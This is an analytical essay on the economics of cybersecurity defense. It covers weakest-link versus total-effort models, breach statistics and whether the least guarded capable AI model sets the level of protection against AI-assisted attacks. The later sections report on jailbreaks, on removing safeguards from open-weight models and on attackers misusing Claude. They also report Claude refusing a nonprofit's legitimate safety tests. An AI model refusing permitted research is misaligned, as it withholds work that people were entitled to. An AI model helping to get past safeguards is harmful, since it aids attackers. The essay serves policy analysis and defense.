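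In equilibrium, the hospital defends each of its ten entrances with an average force of 2.5, or 25 in total. The attacker does nothing half the time. The other half, it picks one entrance at random and attacks with an average force of 2.5, so its overall average is 1.25. The hospital uses twenty times as much force as the attacker on average and still loses the network a quarter of the time.

More entrances make this worse. With twenty, the hospital's expected payoff falls to zero. With forty, defending every entrance costs so much that the hospital's best strategy is to leave the whole network undefended half the time. By contrast, if the hospital has ten redundant systems instead of ten entrances, and the attacker must bring down all of them, attacks occur only 0.5% of the time.

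Clark and Konrad (2007) also studied a single defender who must hold every target. According to Kovenock and Roberson, the attacker in that model attacks all the targets at once. In that model, more force improves the odds at a target but doesn't guarantee a win, so attacking several raises the chance of at least one success. An attacker whose software can probe every entrance with almost no effort probably behaves more like the attacker in Clark and Konrad's model.

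That doesn't make the defense hopeless, because an entrance can have several barriers behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers AI systems that make N independent attempts on a target with n layers of defense. If each layer fails with probability p, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

If ten layers each fail 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets past all of them is about 0.1%. Every additional layer lets the defender withstand 2.3 times as many attempts at the same risk. To withstand a million times as many, the defender needs 17 more layers.

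Attackers who learn from their failures are more dangerous. If a layer stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, fifteen layers that take twenty tries each hold for only about 300 tries. The defender then has to notice the attacker before the last layer breaks. Suppose each try has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, and the defender repairs every layer after catching an attacker. In Lohn's model, 100,000 separate attackers together then have less than a 5% chance of even one success, and doubling the number of layers lowers that chance to about one in a hundred million.

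These figures again depend on independent layers. If one stolen administrator password opens ten of the fifteen, the defender really has six.

### Waiting for the first attack

It can be rational to fix a weakness only after a break-in if the defender doesn't know beforehand where the weak point is. Böhme and Moore (2010) call this situation the iterated weakest link. In each round, the defender decides which threats to block, and the attacker uses the cheapest remaining way in, provided it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs, but the defender can only estimate this. After an attack, the defender knows one more weakness and can fix it.

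In their example, the asset is worth $1 million and there are 25 possible attacks, each of which would cost the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. A defender who knows the true costs blocks the first eleven, and no attacks follow. Under uncertainty, the best strategy depends on whether the defender gets another chance:

| Uncertainty about attack costs | Defenses bought in advance, with only one chance | Defenses bought in advance, with later chances | Rounds with an attack, with later chances |
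|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who can invest only once buys an extra defense to be safe when slightly uncertain, but buys nothing when very uncertain, because the money would probably go to the wrong places. A defender who can invest again later buys a few defenses first and uses the attacks that follow to decide where to put the rest. At uncertainty level 1, waiting raises the share of rounds with an attack from 2.4% to 6.1%, but also raises the return on security spending from 31% to 53%.

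Similarly, when British banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as they had expected. But criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then started giving customers devices that check PINs for online payments.

Böhme and Moore point out that their model counts only the defender's own losses. A hospital that waits for an attack to reveal where it should invest may save money while its patients or partners bear the harm. Waiting also makes sense only if the defender can absorb the loss from the first attack and fix the weakness before the second. In the example, an attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value. The same reasoning doesn't justify waiting when an attack could destroy the asset or kill many people. Defenders would also have less time to learn from the first victim if AI-assisted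 attackers could exploit a new weakness at hundreds of organizations in a day.

### Careless partners

A breach at one defender can also spread to others. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies this problem, which gives a party a reason to neglect its own defenses when others neglect theirs.

Suppose two hospitals share a connection. An unprotected hospital has a 20% chance of a direct break-in. Any hospital whose partner is unprotected, even a protected one, also has a 20% chance of catching an infection through the connection. Either event destroys data worth 100, but a hospital can lose the data only once. Protection costs 17 and stops direct break-ins, but not infections from the partner.

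If the partner is protected, protection saves the hospital 20 on average, more than its cost of 17. If the partner is unprotected, an infection destroys the data 20% of the time even if the hospital protects itself, so protection saves only 80% of 20, or 16, which is less than it costs. Both hospitals buying protection is therefore an equilibrium, at a cost of 17 each, but so is neither buying it, at an expected loss of 36 each.

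Here a hospital does less because others do too little, whereas under total effort it does less because others already do enough. One hospital's improvement can therefore encourage others. Suppose ten hospitals are connected and protection costs each of them 10. Protection is then worthwhile for a hospital only if at most three of its partners are unprotected. If no hospital is protected, none will start, because protection would save each only 2.7. But if somebody persuades six to protect themselves, the other four will follow, and the first six will then want to stay protected too.

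Getting everyone to join and share the costs is harder. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) proves that no system of taxes and rewards can guarantee optimal investment, voluntary participation by every party and a balanced budget all at once. A hospital that opts out still benefits when the others become safer, which limits what it will pay to join.

### Most weak targets are never attacked

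A serious objection to applying weakest-link reasoning to the whole Internet is that most users ignore most security advice, yet most of them escape harm in any given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) argues that this is because someone who attacks large numbers of people needs to make money on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the accounts would bring in.

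They conclude that a mass attacker faces a total-effort defense. A fraudster who sends the same message to a million people depends on how many of them fall for it. Each careful recipient reduces the average return, and if enough recipients are careful, the fraud becomes unprofitable, so careless users can free ride on careful ones.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that there are too few attackers to target every user individually. Even two million attackers would face a thousand Internet users each. Automated attacks such as mass phishing can reach everybody, but they are a minority of possible attacks, and they quickly attract attention. Any attack that takes work on each victim requires an easy way to find the right victims. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* likewise concludes that only a tiny fraction of users will ever see such an attack.

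Attack records fit this description of a selective attacker. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predicted that mass attackers would mostly use easily exploited flaws, prefer one flaw per software version, and be slow to adopt new ones. Data on two million attack signatures supported these predictions.

The objection is convincing for ordinary cybercrime, but Herley limits the argument to attackers who want money. A spy or a terrorist doesn't need to make a profit. Even for criminals, the argument depends on how much an attempt costs, and AI can make attempts much cheaper.

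### If an attack costs $1 instead of $100

An attack is profitable only if

probability of success × gain from success > cost of the attack

Suppose an attempt costs a criminal $100 worth of time, and AI labor cuts that cost to $1. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Target | Chance of success | Gain | Expected gain | Profitable at $100? | Profitable at $1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with an unpatched server | 5% | $100,000 | $5,000 | yes | yes |
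| Medical practice with a reused password | 2% | $3,000 | $60 | no | yes |
| Charity with an outdated website | 1% | $1,000 | $10 | no | yes |
| Home user with an old router | 1% | $200 | $2 | no | yes |
| Home user with an old router and little to steal | 1% | $20 | $0.20 | no | no |

The hospital was worth attacking all along. The medical practice, the charity and the first home user were just as weak before, but too small to attack profitably. To become unprofitable again, the practice would have to cut the attacker's chance of success from 2% to about 0.03%, or roughly six halvings. AI may help, but the practice has to do this only because the attacker's costs fell. Cheap attempts also make strong targets worth attacking, even when success is unlikely. A 1 in 100,000 chance of stealing $5 million from a bank is worth $50, so an attempt that costs less than that is profitable on average.

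Lowering the cost of each attempt also makes it easier to find the right victims. Suppose a successful attack brings in $2,000, but only one target in 10,000 is vulnerable. At $100 an attempt, the criminal needs one success in 20 to break even. By Herley's formula, that requires a sign of vulnerability that is about 500 times as common among vulnerable targets as among the rest. For comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among women without it. At $1 an attempt, the criminal needs only one success in 2,000, so a sign that is five times as common among vulnerable targets is enough.

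Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to software flaws. According to lucavauda's blog post *Failure got cheap*, they argue that if finding and exploiting a flaw becomes very cheap, thousands of niche programs with few users become worth attacking. The relevant cost is that of using the least guarded AI model capable of the work, since the attacker chooses the tool as well as the target.

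The attacker also has to pay to collect the money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need money mules, who pass the money on in a form that can't be reversed, often without knowing it is stolen. Herley thinks the main limit on this kind of theft is the supply of mules, not passwords. If it costs $150 to collect the first home user's $200, the expected gain drops to $0.50, so even an attack that costs $1 loses money. For that attack to pay, AI labor would have to make collection cheaper as well.

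Ransomware attackers avoid much of this difficulty because victims pay them directly. Self-insurance can help others here too. A practice with good backups has less reason to pay, and if enough practices have good backups, attacks on practices may stop being profitable.

The expected gains in the table also leave out connections between targets. If the medical practice shares a network with the hospital, an attacker who gets into the practice may also reach the hospital's data. Even a 2% chance of a way into the hospital could then be worth far more than the $60 expected from the practice alone.

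## What do records of real breaches show?

Breach records could in principle reveal which aggregation rule applies in practice. Someone would have to measure the effort of every party that shares a defense, including parties that nobody ever hacked, and check whether losses follow the lowest effort, the average or the highest. Suppose three networks each connect three hospitals:

| Network | Efforts | Lowest | Average | Highest |
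|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 1, 4, 16 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under weakest link, network A should lose the least and network B the most. Under total effort, A and B should do equally well, and C worse. Under best shot, B should be the safest and C the least safe. With data on enough networks, a statistician could estimate the exponent r in the generalized mean, which measures how close the rule is to weakest link or best shot.

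Hardly anyone has such data. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues write in *Mind the Gap* that organizations have long considered information on their security, incidents and losses too sensitive to share. They propose cryptographic methods that compute figures for a whole group without revealing any member's data. Insurers come closer than most to having the data, because they ask clients about their security before selling a policy and later learn which clients suffered losses. But to find the aggregation rule, an insurer would also need to know whose systems connect to whose.

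### Why records of victims mislead

Most breach records cover only the victims, which can make weakest-link problems look more common than they are. Imagine 1,000 hospitals with separate systems, so that each hospital's security depends only on its own effort. Half are careful and have a 1% chance of a breach each year, and the other half are careless and have a 10% chance. On average, there are 55 breaches a year, 50 of them at careless hospitals. Someone who read only the breach reports would see that 91% of breaches were at careless hospitals and might wrongly conclude that everyone's security depends on the weakest link.

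The effect of barriers in series is similarly missing from breach records. If each of five barriers stops half of the attackers who reach it, 31 out of 32 attackers fail, and they don't appear in the records because they cause no breach. An investigator of the one successful attack sees five defenses that didn't work, although removing any one of them would have doubled the number of breaches.

Data on organizations that escaped harm would solve only part of the problem, because attackers target some organizations more often than others. Suppose a large hospital faces 100 serious attempts a year and stops 99% of them, while a small clinic faces five and stops 90%. The hospital can expect one break-in a year and the clinic one every two years, so the hospital gets hacked twice as often despite its better defenses.

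In *SoK*, a review of studies that measure cyber harm, Woods and Böhme show that simple statistics link more security spending, and even installing updates, to more break-ins. Once a study accounts for how many attackers an organization faces and how exposed it is, measured security explains a good deal of the difference in break-ins, especially if the study measures security in several ways. So security effort does seem to reduce break-ins. But to identify the aggregation rule, a study would also have to test whether a hospital's security lowers losses for others on its network, not just for the hospital itself.

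### How attackers get in

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents from November 2024 through October 2025. More than 22,000 of these were confirmed breaches, in which data reached someone who had no right to it. The victims were in 145 countries. Almost a hundred organizations contributed data, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms.

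That makes the sample very large but not random. Verizon puts the margin of error for breaches at up to 0.9 percentage points, which accounts for chance but not for how Verizon learns of breaches. For this edition, it also collected much more data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns, so some of the changes since the previous year may come from the collection method.

Among breaches not caused by accidents or misuse by insiders, 31% began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Phishing, which uses deceptive messages, accounted for 16%, abuse of login credentials, such as stolen passwords, for 13%, and pretexting, in which the attacker persuades a victim with an invented story, for 6%.

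Each route accounts for less than a third of breaches, so an organization that closes one still has to guard the others. This is consistent with attackers having alternative routes, in which case the least guarded route limits protection. But we can't tell from these shares how many attackers would have given up if their route had been closed and how many would have tried another.

Accounts of the report differ on stolen credentials because Verizon gives more than one figure. Breaches that began with stolen credentials made up 13% of the total, down from 22% a year earlier. Verizon has since added pretexting to its list of first steps, and without that change the new figure would have been 16%. Credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39% of breaches.

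The difference between 13% and 39% means that in roughly a quarter of breaches, attackers got in some other way and abused credentials later. For these attackers, the login was a further barrier in series. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, can therefore stop some intruders who got in through an unpatched flaw. It protects one of several alternative routes into the network, and once attackers are inside, it adds a barrier whichever route they took.

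Verizon also worked with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on records of AI misuse. Between March 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic took action against 793 attackers who had misused its models. Of the break-in methods they sought help with, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Most of the techniques were already well known.

Phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in recent years, and Verizon thinks AI may not be making phishing more successful against organizations. That is possible, but a steady share is weak evidence for it. If AI made every route of attack twice as productive, the number of breaches would double and every share would stay the same. Anthropic's records also leave out attackers the company didn't catch and those who used other developers' models.

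### When the weak point is a supplier

Third parties played a part in 48% of all breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. This looks like strong evidence for weakest link, because a supplier's failure harms its customers. But Verizon combines three situations in which protection depends on different things:

| The third party's role | What protects the customer |
|---|---|
| Its software contains the flaw that attackers exploit | The supplier's patch, which serves every customer (best shot), and the customer's speed in installing it |
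| It stores the customer's data | The supplier's security and the customer's care with its own account there |
| It has access to the customer's network | The less careful of the two (weakest link) |

The third-party figure also overlaps with the 31% of breaches that began with an exploited flaw, since most of those flaws were in suppliers' products. Exploited flaws could account for more than half of the third-party breaches. The industry figures in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) are consistent with this. In manufacturing, 38% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 61% involved a third party. In healthcare the figures were 20% and 32%, and education and finance fell in between on both measures. So third-party breaches can increase simply because attackers are exploiting more flaws in widely used software.

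A hacking campaign in August 2025 comes closer to a true weakest-link problem. Attackers stole digital keys from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the customer database Salesforce, and used them to copy data that other companies kept in Salesforce. The victims included Google and the security company Zscaler, which are presumably more careful about security than most companies.

Even here, customers had some control. Verizon traces many such incidents to missing multifactor authentication, keys that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed. A customer could also limit its losses by giving the add-on access to less data, much as the landowner on Anarchia could partly wall off a careless neighbor.

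### Patches that come late

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers have already used. Verizon examined more than 13,000 organizations and found that they fully fixed only 26% of the cataloged flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Organizations fully fixed 26% of the flaws, meaning they patched every affected machine. They patched another 58% on only some machines and left 16% completely unpatched. How much partial patching helps depends on the aggregation rule. If an intruder can take over a hospital's whole network from any unpatched server, patching 99 servers out of 100 is little better than patching none, and the 26% is the figure that matters. If each unpatched server exposes only the data stored on it, patching 99 gives the hospital 99% of the benefit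 of patching all 100.

When security depends on the weakest link, even a clear improvement in patching may hardly help a large group. Verizon found that 35% of cases in which a scanner had detected a listed flaw were still open after four weeks in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. Suppose ten hospitals share a network, and each independently patches one affected server. The chance that all ten patch within four weeks is 1.3% at the 2025 rate and still only 4.3% at the better 2024 rate. If security depended on total effort instead, the difference between the two years would matter much more, because the 2025 rate leaves 30% more servers open.

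Old flaws also remain dangerous. Of the listed flaws that attackers were still exploiting, they targeted nearly half almost every day, and about 80% of these frequently attacked flaws dated from before 2024. The last organization to patch can therefore give attackers a way in for years.

These figures could reflect a heavier workload rather than less effort by defenders. The typical organization had 16 listed flaws to fix in 2025, up from 11. Defenders also patched 63.7 million cases before the flaws were added to the catalog, 30% more than a year earlier, though this was a smaller share of the total. The time an organization takes to install a patch is an imperfect measure of effort because it also depends on how many other patches are waiting. AI that finds flaws faster could lengthen that queue.

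### Takedown companies that didn't share

A better way to study shared defense is to observe what several defenders know and do about the same attacks. Banks hire takedown companies to get fake banking websites removed, and each company keeps a list of the sites it has found. For *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing*, Moore and Clayton (2008) collected six months of such lists from several sources, including two takedown companies, and monitored the sites until they disappeared. They could therefore see when one company knew about a fake site but the company hired to remove it did not.

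*An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense*, a slide presentation by Moore and Clayton (2008), gives figures for the last three months of 2007. In that period, one company never learned of 2,219 sites that impersonated its client banks, and those sites stayed up for 112 hours on average. The sites it knew about stayed up for an average of between 13 and 51 hours, depending on whether others also knew about them and who found them first. Moore later told *Harvard Magazine*, in "Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers", that the company under contract was unaware of more than a third of the pages impersonating banks.

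Over the full six months, phishing sites lasted about five days longer if the responsible company never heard of them, and two days longer if it heard late. In *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a summary on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, Moore and Clayton use what they call a rough and ready model to estimate the extra money at risk at $326 million a year.

For any one fake site, detection could be best shot, because a single company's discovery is enough to get the site removed. Across thousands of sites, each company's discoveries would add to the total. But both depend on the companies sharing what they find. Otherwise, a bank benefits only from the discoveries of the company it pays. So the aggregation rule can depend on contracts and habits of secrecy as well as on the technology.

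Moore and Clayton want the companies to share their lists, as anti-virus companies have shared samples of malicious code since the early 1990s. They think the banks could insist on it because the banks pay the companies. Eric Olson, a vice president at the takedown company Cyveillance, objected in a comment on the blog post. He argued that finding fake sites quickly takes a lot of investment, and that companies that had to give the results to weaker competitors would move their money and staff to other products.

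Olson's objection is the standard free-riding argument that sharing makes each discovery more useful but may reduce the number of discoveries. Moore and Clayton measured the harm from secrecy at the companies' existing level of effort, so their data can't show how much that effort would fall if sharing were compulsory. The anti-virus industry is evidence that it needn't collapse, and paying for each useful report could preserve more of the incentive.

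### Infected computers and their internet providers

Criminals send most spam through botnets, which are networks of infected computers that they control remotely. The owners often don't know their computers are infected, but their internet provider can warn them or cut off their connection. Providers have a strong reason to free ride, because a provider that acts has to deal with annoyed customers, while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere who get less spam.

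van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, used a spam trap, an internet domain that nobody had ever used for real email. Between 2005 and 2008 it received connections from 138 million different internet addresses, which the team matched to countries and providers. The count is imperfect because several computers can share an address and one computer can use several over time. The patterns held up, however, when the team checked them against the volume of spam and against daily averages.

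Ten of the thousands of providers worldwide accounted for about 30% of all spam-sending addresses in 2008, and 50 accounted for over half. The next 150 added only eight percentage points. If the top 50 cut their infections by half, the worldwide total would fall by more than a quarter, unless criminals replaced the lost machines elsewhere.

This is much closer to total effort than to weakest link, because each infected computer adds some spam and each cleaned one takes some away. The team is optimistic because governments can reach 50 large providers, whereas persuading thousands of small, obscure ones to cooperate would be nearly hopeless. They don't extend this optimism to every crime. Someone who wants to host an illegal website needs only one provider that ignores complaints, so the least careful provider can undo the work of the rest.

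Providers of similar size differed by a factor of 100 or more in the number of infected machines on their networks. Even within the United States or Germany, the gap was at least tenfold. The same 34 providers were among the 50 with the most infected machines in all four years. Such large differences under the same laws suggest that providers have a lot of choice in how much they do. One provider with more than four million customers contacted about 1,000 of them a month, though an infection rate of only 1% would have meant 40,000 infected machines.

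Large providers did slightly better per customer than small ones, contrary to a common belief that they can neglect security because they are too big to block. Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010), which summarizes another version of the research, reports that government efforts also seem to reduce infection rates.

### A few enormous breaches

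Verizon's percentages are shares of breaches, so a breach that exposes 80 people's records counts as much as one that exposes 80 million people's. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) instead analyzes the sizes of 2,253 publicly reported US breaches from 2005 to 2015, all with estimates of the number of records exposed.

Breach sizes spanned eight orders of magnitude and roughly followed a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. This distribution has a heavy tail: enormous breaches are rare, but far more common than they would be if size itself followed a bell curve. A single enormous breach can make a year look like the start of a trend. After accounting for the heavy tail, Edwards and colleagues found that, despite the headlines, breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent over the decade.

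Edwards and colleagues suggest that the heavy tail may simply reflect differences in company size. Company sizes also follow a log-normal distribution, and larger companies probably hold more records, so a breach at a larger company exposes more of them. If that is right, losses add up across companies, some of which have far more to lose. The heavy tail would then not be evidence of a weakest-link problem, in which one failure exposes everybody.

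So the number of careless companies is a poor guide to where more security would help. Suppose one company holds 80 million records, a thousand others hold 10,000 each, and all have the same chance of a breach. Halving the risk at the large company prevents eight times as much expected loss as halving it at all the others. But the public records can't confirm the explanation, because they include only breaches that became public and contain little information about whose security failed. Also, nearly two thirds of the breaches in the full dataset were accidents, such as lost laptops, with no attacker involved.

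### Change Healthcare

In February 2024, criminals broke into Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. Andrew Witty, the chief executive of its parent company, UnitedHealth Group, told Congress that they used stolen credentials to log in to a remote-access portal that lacked multifactor authentication, then moved through Change Healthcare's systems and copied data. They released ransomware nine days after getting in. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million and later estimated that the breach had affected about 190 million people.

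The company handled about 15 billion transactions a year. When it disconnected its systems to contain the attack, healthcare providers across the country could no longer submit claims or receive payments as usual. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals that March, 94% reported financial harm and 74% direct effects on patient care.

How the attackers got in fits the weakest-link model, because multifactor authentication on the company's other portals didn't help once they had found one without it. Such gaps are still common. Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organizations had fixed every case of missing or poorly secured multifactor authentication on their cloud accounts. But the company also failed to stop the attackers during the nine days they spent inside, when another barrier or an alert security team might have done so.

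The losses across the sector followed a different pattern, because only Change's own security effort determined whether the service worked for everyone who relied on it. Even hospitals with excellent security couldn't submit their claims through Change, and terrible security at one hospital wouldn't have stopped anyone else's claims.

So asking every hospital to improve its own security would have done little to prevent this shutdown. An insurer covering a thousand hospitals has also spread its risk much less than it seems if most of them send their claims through the same company.

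A hospital could guard against a shutdown at the company that handles its claims by arranging for a second company to handle them too. If each company has a 5% chance of a shutdown in a given year, and the shutdowns are independent, the chance that both shut down in the same year is only 0.25%. This makes the service closer to best shot, because the better-protected company can keep processing claims even if the other fails. But the second company also gives attackers another way to reach the patients' records. If both companies hold the same records and each has an independent 5% chance of a data theft, the chance that somebody steals them rises from 5% to almost 10%.

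## Does the least guarded AI model set the level of protection?

Someone who wants an AI model's help with an attack needs only one model that will give it, just as the criminals who broke into Change Healthcare needed only one portal without multifactor authentication. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can, after minimal testing, freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly.

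The weakest-link argument only makes sense for a particular task and a particular attacker. Let M be the set of models that can do the task well enough and that this attacker can get hold of. Let s be the strength of a model's safeguards, measured by the days of work an attacker needs to get the harmful help in spite of them. Then

protection = the smallest s of any model in M

Attackers can choose among models, and a well-informed attacker will choose the easiest one to misuse. A badly guarded model doesn't lower the level of protection if it can't do the task or the attacker can't reach it. If a search engine or a hired hacker would do the job just as well, AI provides no uplift, so safeguards on the models don't prevent the attack.

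### What one developer's extra effort buys

Suppose developer A releases the first model that can do a certain harmful task in January, with safeguards that take 10 days to bypass. Developer B follows in March with safeguards that take 4 days. In July, a third developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Its safeguards give no protection against someone who runs their own copy.

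| Period | Protection | If A doubles its safeguards | If B matches A's original safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| March to June | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| From July | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A's extra effort helps for two months, until the first capable model with weaker safeguards comes out. B's extra effort helps for four months, although B never had the best model. If the third developer waited until September to release its model, B's safeguards would matter for two months longer. A law that binds only large developers might strengthen A's safeguards without changing the minimum level of protection for long.

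It is reasonable to set the open-weight model's protection at zero if the attacker has some skill. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers of closed models rely on filters, monitoring and bans, all of which require control over access. These developers can also reverse a mistake. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 after outside testers found problems, but could not have withdrawn its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

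### How long the lead lasts

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1.

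By December 3, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days, but only because 29 more days had passed. The 64-day figure is the better measure of the time gained through safeguards, because that is how long only closed models had that level of ability. Nobody knows yet how long today's best closed models will keep their lead.

Hacking ability seems to spread more slowly than general ability. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months in general ability for the first months of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares closed models with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

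The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a similar result in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that these models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on 70 short tasks, but on a long simulated attack on a company network, it matched only a model released almost seven months before it. So a single developer's lead can vary by task.

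A lead of this length is useful only if defenders act quickly. The median organization in Verizon's data took 43 days to fix a known flaw completely. If a new closed model makes a flaw easy to find and the lead is 64 days, somebody has to find the flaw and write the patch within three weeks for the median organization to fix it in time. Organizations much slower than the median will still be exposed when the lead ends.

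The developer of an open model can also extend the closed developers' lead by delaying the release of its weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. This gave defenders two more weeks for tasks that no other poorly guarded model could do.

### Capable but barely guarded

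GLM-5.2 shows how far safeguards can lag capability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls it probably the most capable open-weight model of its time, with cyber ability similar to that of a closed model from February. In a test of building exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw), GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the possible points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 earned 38%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organizations, earned 57%.

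CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 thirty cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI tried to get harmful help only by prompting the model. An attacker running a private copy could remove the safeguards, so the results show them at their best.

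The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. The GLM-5.2 result seems to contradict CAISI's finding that the model refused most malicious requests, but the wording of the tasks may explain the difference. Claude's refusals also show a drawback of strict safeguards, since SaferAI was doing legitimate safety research.

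The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google. These are inputs that get a model to comply with many kinds of harmful request. So even when no open-weight model can do a task, the least guarded closed model may be easy to misuse, though its developer can still fix it.

Whether a model belongs in M depends on the task, and often on how many attempts the attacker can make. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 often completed the early steps of an attack but never finished any of the multi-stage scenarios in one set of tests. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released a month after GLM-5.2, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). At that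 rate, if attempts were independent, 22 of them would give a 90% chance of at least one success. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and defenders of a real network might notice the first attempt.

Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome on any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. So in July 2026, Kimi K3 belonged in M for attacking a small, weakly defended network but not for building the most powerful exploits.

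### What survives the release of weights

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, AISI's safeguards researchers rated careful selection of training data and full-access audits among the most important ways to make open-weight models safer.

If a developer leaves harmful material out of the training data, the model never learns it, so there is less for an attacker to unlock. AISI, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that this could be more than ten times as effective as defenses added after training at withstanding attempts to retrain the model for harm. Under the rule, leaving the material out removes the model from M for that task rather than strengthening its safeguards.

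Filtering probably won't work equally well for every task. Casper and colleagues report that it has greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology, although one test on gpt-oss found it ineffective. They think it is an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

A full-access audit lets testers alter the model as an attacker might, so they can estimate the worst that people could do with it. The audit protects people only if the developer is willing to hold the model back when the results are bad. AISI also sees some value in filters that a developer ships with an open model. People who run the model can switch the filters off, but the filters still help against accidents and unsophisticated users.

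### Do attackers really switch?

Anthropic's records suggest that many attackers use well-guarded models even when a less guarded one would do, contrary to what the minimum rule predicts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Some of its results also appear in Verizon's report.

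They summarized what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attack techniques, which gave 13,873 observations. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help and through which interface, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

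So attackers continued to use a guarded developer's models, sometimes for serious work. Claude may have been the only model good enough for some of them. But 69% of the accounts used it to develop malware or other tools, and only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a network. Less guarded models could probably have handled some of the simpler programming.

Anthropic can't see attackers who went elsewhere, so switching could explain the rise from 33% to 56%. Suppose 100 low-risk and 50 higher-risk attackers use Claude in the first half of the year, so a third are higher-risk. If 61 of the low-risk attackers then move to an open-weight model, the higher-risk share rises to 56%, although there are still 50 higher-risk attackers. If higher-risk attackers left instead, the figures would understate how much the danger had grown.

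Guru and colleagues also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they say better detection may explain part of the rise. Since the score measures how much the model could help, a more capable Claude might have raised the scores of attackers who hadn't changed. The study is good evidence that some attackers don't switch, but it can't show what share do.

### Why safeguards above the minimum still help

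An attacker who switches to an unguarded model may still do less harm with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal earns $2,000 from each successful attack and spends $20 on each attempt. With the best model, 5% of attempts succeed, for an average profit of $80 per attempt. With the best unguarded model, 2% succeed, for an average profit of $20 per attempt. Setting up the unguarded model also costs $5,000 in time and equipment.

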